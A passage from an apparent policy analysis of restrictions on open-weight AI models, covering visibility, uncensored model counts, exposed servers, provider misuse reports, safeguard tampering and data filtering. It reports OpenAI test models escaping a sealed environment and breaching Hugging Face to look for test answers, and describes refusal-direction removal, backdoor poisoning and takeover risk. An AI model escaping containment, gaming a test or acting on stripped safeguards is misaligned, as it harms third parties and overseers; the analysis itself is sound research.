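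Companies have more to lose from breaking the law, and some are cautious even without a ban. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says that worries about where data goes already limit the use of Chinese-hosted models in regulated Western industries, although running the weights on a company's own servers removes much of the worry. The companies in CNBC's OpenRouter figures are evidently less cautious, but most would presumably obey a clear ban, since customers and auditors can ask which model a product runs on.

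Foreign companies can switch to hosts outside the United States without breaking any law. If a Brazilian business could no longer use Kimi on American servers, it could rent the model from a Chinese host the next day. The United States would then lose track of a customer that wasn't trying to hide.

Criminals matter most for the break-even calculation, but none of these studies observed them. Programmers who label their work on a public website are very different from criminals. Someone who already risks prison for fraud or hacking is unlikely to worry about an extra penalty for using a banned model. The effort involved and the quality of the alternatives should matter more.

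After the Amazon report, Anthropic gave other models the same vulnerability, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was trying to get the order lifted. But if the result is right, a hacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done that particular job just as well with a model that nobody can monitor.

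Blocked users may have no adequate substitute for harder tasks. Until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, an attacker without access to Mythos 5 had to use something less capable. Restricting the most capable models works best in the months before a substitute exists.

Amateurs are harder to predict. Someone idly curious about running a scam may give up at the first obstacle, as the Italians who never installed a VPN did, or may wait, as Civitai's users did, for someone more determined to post a link.

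## What can be seen of open and closed models, and whether it prevents harm

The argument that a ban hides risk also needs it to be true that regulators and defenders would see less in the channels people moved to, and that seeing less would mean preventing less harm. Both claims depend on what there is to see. An outsider might want to know about:

- The model itself: can people other than the developer examine the weights?
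- Its use: can anyone see what users ask it to do?
- Its spread: does anyone know who holds copies and who is running them?
- Its developer's testing: has the developer disclosed what it checked before release, and what it found?

| Who can see | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open-weight model after a ban on hosting and import | Secret state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Anyone with the hardware | The developer and testers it invites; others can only ask it questions | Researchers abroad, and those at home if the law exempts them | The state |
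| Its use | The cloud company if there is one, otherwise nobody | The developer or its partner | Foreign cloud companies, otherwise nobody | The state |
| Its spread | Anyone, in part, from download counts and internet scans | The developer, unless somebody steals the weights | Anyone, in smaller part, mostly from internet scans | The state |
| The developer's testing | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Anyone, if the developer published it | The state |

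Outsiders can examine an open-weight model but can't see most of its use. They can't examine a closed model, and only the company can see how it is used. The signatories of Microsoft's industry letter warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's reply, objects that it is very difficult to monitor how people use open ones. Both are right, and Z.ai accepts both points in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing these risks that it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The guide lists outside scrutiny among the benefits of open weights and "loss of visibility for developers" among the risks. It adds that closed developers also have a limited view of what their customers finally do with a model.

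Whether a developer tests a model has little to do with whether the weights are public. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release to see how dangerous it could become. Closed developers also choose what to disclose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks. These frameworks describe the tests a company intends to run, but the results would be more useful. A disclosure rule could cover both open and closed models.

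A ban on open-weight models makes use harder to see mainly when the models are already public. If a government bans the hosting of such a model, the weights stay in circulation and requests move from American cloud companies to foreign ones or to private machines. If a government stops a developer from publishing a new model, the developer can still sell access to it and log every request. Outsiders can't examine the weights, but the developer can see how the model is used, unless users choose a foreign open-weight model instead.

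Neither type of ban would affect a secret state model. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, foreign researchers would find it harder to judge how good Chinese models were.

### Counting modified models

People who remove a model's safeguards usually advertise it, often by calling the result "uncensored", so researchers can search for these models and count them. For the most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, looked through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. This left 3,471 original uncensored models, where the uploader had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of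 such models, all dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. No human checked the sorting, so the totals are approximate.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy, and those were still available with a warning label. This is a problem for the claim that visibility prevents harm, because Hugging Face could see all of these models and did nothing about most of them.

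In November 2025 people began using Heretic, the free software that later drew a legal notice from Meta. It removes a model's safeguards with a single typed command. Uploaders had been publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. Uncensored models don't always comply with unsafe requests. In an earlier study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, they complied with 74% of them.

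10a Labs argues that deleting an original achieves little because other people have already copied it, on average 2.4 times. But one uploader's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, and the other originals average just under two each. Three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies, and one of them, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that those models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many. Hugging Face could probably make uncensored models much harder to find by acting against a few accounts it already knows about.

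None of this shows how many people use the models for harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub built to work with uncensored models, and its classifier labeled a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and nine programs were dedicated malware generators. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That is an average of about seven each, so most were probably small personal projects.

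### Counting exposed servers

Internet scans can detect some of the models people run on their own machines. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, answers only requests from the same computer by default, but the owner can change one setting to let anyone on the internet use the model. Researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for machines open to the internet in this way over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries, with a little over 30% in China according to The Hacker News (2026).

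The total overstates how many were running at any one time. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted only 10,600 instances that Censys was confident about.

A scan can show which models a machine offers, whether they can operate other software (nearly half could), and sometimes the standing instructions the owner has given them. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about one in 900, with a standard set of instructions to ignore safety rules, although its researchers could read the instructions on only some machines. They could not see what anyone asked the models to do. They also could not identify the type of network that nearly a fifth of the machines were on, which makes it hard to contact the owners.

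An exposed server is dangerous mainly because strangers can use it. A spammer can generate messages on someone else's computer for free, with nobody checking. But a careful criminal who leaves Ollama on its default setting never shows up in a scan.

A ban on hosting and importing Chinese models in the United States would affect these signals very unevenly:

| Signal | After the ban |
|---|---|
| Listings and download counts on Hugging Face | Lost for the banned models |
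| Programs on GitHub that name the models | Partly lost, as programmers stop naming them |
| Publicly reachable servers | Mostly kept, though some owners would hide theirs |
| Requests to American cloud companies | Lost |
| Requests to closed providers | Kept, and probably more numerous |
| Use on a private machine | Never visible |

Losing the listings would inconvenience researchers, but they could count uploads on Chinese sites such as ModelScope, which 10a Labs left out. Losing the cloud companies' logs would be more serious, because a company that sees an attack in progress can cut the customer off. There seem to be no published figures on how often cloud companies catch people misusing the open-weight models they host. The best evidence on what monitoring achieves comes from the developers of closed models.

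### What providers catch

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it is not a count of criminals. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won about a tenth of the appeals. A more relevant figure is the 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 that Anthropic knew enough about to study in detail.

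Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation reports. The company made 12,614 of them after matching users' uploads to known abuse images. Nobody can send such a report about a person who makes images offline with an open-weight model.

The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) give a better idea of what monitoring can and can't do. They cover December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic chose them because they were unusual. Anthropic also sells monitored models, so it has an interest in showing that monitoring works, although several of the cases are unflattering.

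The best evidence that closed models have a benefit is the case of a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help. It does not allege that the researcher meant any harm, but the filters would also have blocked someone who did. With open weights, the researcher could have removed the safeguards from the strongest model available.

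In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, covert access to American models. The platform hid the content of its requests by using a service that keeps no records. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and then modified the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't disclose which models those were. Critics expect a ban on open weights to cause this kind of displacement, but here a closed provider caused it by enforcing its rules.

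Monitoring can also detect misuse too late to prevent harm. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of its hacking and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A Chinese company used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through fake dating profiles. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud was apparent only to someone who could see the whole operation.

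In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design. But the finished system runs on a local model, so Anthropic could not stop it.

Each provider sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did in several of its cases, but no provider has records of what somebody did with a private copy of a model.

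Users can also be wrong about who sees their requests. Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance camera data about a single person. If the account is accurate, Anthropic saw some use of a Chinese service that should have been invisible to any American company. Regulators shouldn't count on such accidents, which couldn't happen to someone running downloaded weights.

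The break-even calculation for a ban depends on the share of harmful projects that somebody catches in time. These reports don't give that share, because providers can't count the people they missed. The reports do support the claim that monitoring use prevents some harm, provided the provider can refuse the request or close the account and the user has no equally good model to turn to. Users of open-weight models often do have such an alternative.

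### What outsiders learn from the weights

It is harder to name a particular harm that somebody prevented by examining published weights, although researchers have learned a lot from them.

Researchers have learned how weak the safeguards are. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity, meaning one pattern in the numbers it computes while answering. If someone suppresses that pattern, the model mostly stops refusing. This finding was important for developers but also useful to people who wanted to remove safeguards. 10a Labs lists the technique among the main ways of making uncensored models.

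Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims. Researchers who design tamper-resistant models often report that the safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other people attack these models, even the best safeguards last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Outsiders could not have run these attacks without the weights.

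Government testers benefit in a similar way. AISI could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models on hacking exercises without Moonshot's permission, and its results give defenders a rough idea of what attackers can now do. Such warnings probably prevent some harm, though nobody has measured how much.

But people can have a model's weights without understanding them. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to a specific prompt. An outsider could test such a model for weeks without typing that prompt, and there is no simple way to find it by looking through the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Having the weights allows a more thorough search, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe.

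Testers can find some flaws without access to a model's weights. Outside testers noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its answers alone, and OpenAI was able to withdraw the faulty update. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, because that model's weights are public. Examining a model therefore prevents the most harm when it happens before the weights are released.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset, which made one of the company's processing machines run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials but apparently did not tamper with any public models. The intruder also gained the ability to change the company's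 private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring flagged the attack. To work out what had happened, staff first tried using leading closed models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

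Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it, or whether that model was open or closed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI had been testing the models in a sealed environment when they escaped and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards for the test.

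Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, takes this as evidence that the risks don't divide neatly into open and closed, or American and Chinese. That seems right. OpenAI kept the weights private and was running the test itself, yet Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI could at least identify the models afterwards, which Hugging Face had been unable to do from its log. If the attacker had been using a private copy of GLM-5.2, quite possibly nobody would ever have identified the model.

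The incident is also good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them. It is weaker evidence that they need open weights, because the filters caused the trouble and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. But such a programme helps only companies that join before an attack, and they would still have to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, advises defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

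### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

The industry letter generalises from this kind of case. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws than a few closed companies can. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access will help attackers more. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

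Defenders can use what a model finds more quickly in software security than in biology. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often write a fix the same day and send it to every user over the internet, and the model that found the flaw can help write the fix. Someone who learns how a virus could become more dangerous has to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. A model might speed up the design, but the rest would still take months or years, and the virus would be spreading in the meantime.

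Computer security and biology also differ in who the defenders are. Anyone who runs a website or a hospital network has to defend it, so computer security has millions of defenders, too many for any company to vet. Far fewer people develop vaccines, and most work at institutions that a provider could check. Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because a filter can't tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same question. If such programmes work, defenders in biology lose relatively little when the weights stay private.

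Computer security doesn't clearly favour openness either. Many organisations take months to install a security fix, and some never do. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it, which made each new detection rule less useful to defenders. Publishing the strongest models straight away would also remove the preparation time that AISI described. But that time is of little use to a small company that can't afford the closed model or whose requests the filters block.

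Amodei would settle such questions by testing models before release. Testers can judge fairly well whether a model helps a novice with the steps of an attack, but they are much worse at estimating how many flaws defenders around the world would fix if they all had the model. A testing regime could therefore easily measure the danger of a release and miss most of the benefit. This is a bigger problem for decisions about computer security than about biology, where even a large benefit to defenders might arrive too late.

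## The case for restricting the most dangerous open models

Supporters of restriction have their best case when they ask for limits on only a few models. They argue that nobody can recall published weights, keep their safeguards in place or see how people use them. Society can tolerate this for most crimes, they say, because each one does limited damage and the police, banks and software companies learn from it, but a biological attack might not leave much time for learning. One successful attack could kill millions of people, so in their view even a slightly higher chance of an attack could outweigh a great many ordinary benefits.

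In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, published in June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing their weights, rather than offering the same models only behind good safeguards, would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years few people or none would die. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An added 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take closer to 0.3%, or some pandemics worse than Covid.

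If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large, since most people could still use the same model through its developer.

These figures depend heavily on how many people want to start a pandemic and are competent enough to try, and Greenblatt admits he is guessing. There is better evidence that models would help such people. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, found that non-experts with AI outperformed trained experts on several tests of complex biosecurity tasks. They also did consistently better than people with only internet search. But they did the tasks on a computer, so the study doesn't show whether the same people could grow a virus in a laboratory.

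### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei accepts most of the argument for restriction but rejects a blanket ban. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights can carry a higher risk than closed ones, for the reasons above. But he thought stopping American companies from using them would not reduce that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

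This is a good objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models, as officials were reportedly considering, but it doesn't apply to a ban on publishing dangerous models, because criminals can't download weights that nobody has posted. Amodei nevertheless opposes banning open-weight models "as a category" and asks for three other measures. Two of them, tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, are mainly meant to stop authoritarian governments from building the strongest models. The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

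Testers would check more capable models before release for cyber risks, biological risks and signs that they don't reliably do what their developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, rather than have lawmakers decide in advance. He also thinks testing has to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He considers this possible for biological weapons because China has as much to fear from them as anyone.

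The July statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. Amodei had answered that seven weeks earlier in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he proposed regulating leading models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release. That power would cover only those four risks and would come with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

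Together, these measures would restrict models based on their capabilities. The same rules would apply to open and closed models, but they would probably restrict open ones more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, vet customers and try again. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either measure. Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse an unsafe release. This is possible only for a closed model, so the regulator would have just one chance to stop an open one.

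Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed the same problem in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He called the July statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" may soon exclude all the best ones.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from such a rule. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would revive accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance, and noted that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But the rule would also bind Anthropic. Two days after the essay, the government issued its order against Fable 5. Under the rule, it would at least have needed an outside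 assessment first.

### How easily safeguards come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for innocent purposes sometimes weakens its safeguards. In recent years researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but tested them in different ways, so it was hard to tell whether any worked.

Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. After the most effective tampering, every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 and kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge.

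A model that answers a request doesn't necessarily answer it well. These 21 models all had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so someone who removed their safeguards would often get confident but poor advice. The result is more worrying for what it implies about larger models, whose safeguards restrict access to more knowledge.

Some of the strongest open-weight models will help with hacking even before anyone tampers with them. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or carry out offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop such code and was about as good at hacking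 as a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. But the same willingness also made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face after its July intrusion.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often 52 models from ten developers refused dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate.

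Gomes's objection that customers can also fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards has support beyond the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used closed models' fine-tuning services, and Hossain and colleagues add that customers can sometimes get harmful training data past a provider's screening.

A provider has more ways to respond, though, because it can interfere with the fine-tuning as it happens or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that both kinds of defence require control over the process. Any testing rule should still cover fine-tuning services.

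### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not remove its dangerous knowledge. Developers may do better to filter that knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of harmful retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which was more than ten times better than earlier defences. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

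O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, though trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, and that no defence they tested held up against a combination of attacks. Their models were also small and fairly weak, and a larger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues.

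Casper and colleagues conclude from several such studies that filtering works best for whole fields of science. It seems to do little about narrow topics or general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. Its value in cybersecurity is unclear, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It can also fail in biology models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of text. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge may persist in these models after filtering, and people can recover it with common techniques.

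A newer idea is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that deleting that part worked about as well as never training on the material, and that the deletion held up well against harmful retraining. The method worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size. A developer could publish the weights without the virology part and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories. Amodei was referring to this research when he wrote that there may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic and the company AE Studio collaborated on the research, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products.

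If these methods work in large models, they would weaken the case for blocking releases, at least in biology. Most users would hardly notice a model's weakness in virology. A state weapons programme could supply the missing knowledge itself, but an amateur, who gains the most from a model's help, probably couldn't.

### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss tests

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that writes convincing scam emails, when a dozen free models already do this equally well. Scammers may do a lot of harm with such models, but blocking this one would prevent almost none of it, so the marginal risk of releasing it is close to zero.

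OpenAI considered both kinds of risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After their changes, the model almost never refused requests. They then compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

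In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small.

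OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was much more thorough than checking whether the finished model refuses bad requests, though OpenAI was evaluating its own model. The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same harmful training. But a determined attacker might have found better training data than OpenAI's researchers did. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that had no safeguards, which ordinary customers could not use. That is a fair way to judge how capable gpt-oss was, but it doesn't measure how much the release added to what people could already get.

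The tests are also weak evidence about later models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued, and gpt-oss is now far behind the best open-weight models.

The main flaw of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they would help with a biological attack, and considers anything above 60 unacceptable. It allows any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model already available. If that model scores 40, the next can score 43, and the seventh new model can reach 61 without the regulator ever refusing a release.

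Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their report, as do Bengio and colleagues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to slowly boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" and says that developers shouldn't justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one.

Closed models are also a questionable baseline, because their developers can monitor their use and withdraw them. If a regulator counts every ability of a closed model as already available, it will let developers release open models with the same abilities but without those protections. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones for years, so hardly any would receive that testing. In the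 same guide, they recognise that testing at release can't establish how much harm a model will do, since users may fine-tune it further.

A fixed threshold avoids the gradual slide, but once somebody has published a model that scores 61, refusing another developer's equally dangerous model achieves very little. It would make sense for a regulator to apply a fixed threshold to the first dangerous release and to judge later models that are no more capable by their marginal risk. The regulator would then have to be strictest with the first developer to cross the threshold, which in December 2026 would most likely be a Chinese one.

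### What a delay is worth

Opponents of restrictions often say, probably correctly, that the weights, or something equally good, will become public eventually. But attackers and defenders both care about when that happens.

UK AISI thinks the months before an open-weight equivalent of a closed model appears have mattered more since April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. In an invented example, a new model can exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After six months 531 are left, and after a year 282. A restriction can therefore cut the harm roughly in half even if every attacker eventually gets the model.

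A delay also prevents whatever harm people would have done in the meantime. Greenblatt estimates that keeping a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons out of circulation for six months would save about 50,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody used the time to prepare. Governments could save more lives by using the time to require companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Greenblatt favours. But six months is very little time to pass and enforce such a law.

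The length of the delay depends on who else can publish. Blocking Amazon's Ergo today would gain no time, while a halt to Chinese releases might gain about twelve weeks, the gap between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's December figures. A restriction covering both the United States and China could gain much more time, depending on developers elsewhere and on the closed companies' security.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, although they doubt that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers. A government that stole a model would also have good reasons to keep it to itself. A particular closed model may therefore take years to leak, even if an open-weight model of equal ability arrives within months.

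A delay is most useful if the people with early access protect everyone else, for instance by fixing flaws in software that millions of people use.

### Waiting for a first serious incident

Alexander takes the danger seriously but would wait for a "foreshock", a first serious but limited incident, before restricting open weights. He thinks the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then overreacts once one has happened. He concludes that campaigning for early action takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so people should save it for threats where waiting for the first incident would be too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Even there, he expects closed models, which are about six months ahead, to give some warning of what open ones will be able to do.

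Alexander doesn't think criminal hacking is a threat of this kind. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. If defenders managed to cope, the world would keep the benefits of open weights, including independence from a few large companies. He values that independence highly and thinks its supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

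Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks an early attack that killed a few people would lead to a ban. He acknowledges the best counterargument, which is that attempts are so rare and AI progresses so quickly that nobody may try an attack between those two points. But he thinks AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will get the public's attention anyway.

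The median is the wrong number to rely on because Greenblatt's estimate comes almost entirely from the rare attack that kills millions. A long list of failures is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is.

Waiting for a first incident before imposing a ban also works badly, because nobody can recall released weights. The ban would leave every earlier model in circulation, including those published while the attacker was preparing. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and its stronger successor 100 days apart. If someone took four months to plan an attack with K3, the successor would already be public when the attack happened.

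The public would also have to learn that an open-weight model was involved, which could be difficult, as Hugging Face found when it tried to identify its attacker. Alexander's approach is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, where an early incident is likely and survivable, but it is much riskier in biology.

### When release becomes unacceptable

Despite his estimate of 100,000 expected deaths, Greenblatt thinks that publishing models of that kind would probably do more good than harm, because he worries more about later, far more capable systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study how to prevent one, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He describes the trade as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would not campaign for such releases,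 but he thinks people mainly worried about a takeover should not campaign against them.

This conclusion depends on premises that many people would reject. Greenblatt says the benefits of release would probably not justify the harm if governments and companies were going to handle later risks sensibly. The benefits would also be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones, which developers could publish without the same danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Anyone who thinks the research benefit is small can use his death estimate to argue for restriction.

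But Greenblatt thinks publishing weights will probably be harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research (he means making algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast) or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects the biological risk to become much greater when models can help design new weapons, rather than help amateurs make known ones. These concerns overlap heavily with the four risks for which Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release.

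In 2025 Greenblatt saw little need to campaign even against releases beyond these limits, because he guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish such capable models. His guess now looks less certain. Hacking is not one of his limits, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which, judging by AISI's tests, gave everyone roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for selected users of Mythos 5.

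## Controls on chips, remote computing and distillation

An American regulator cannot bar a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but it can try to deny the developer what it needs to make one. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, bought or rented, and is easier with a better model to copy from.

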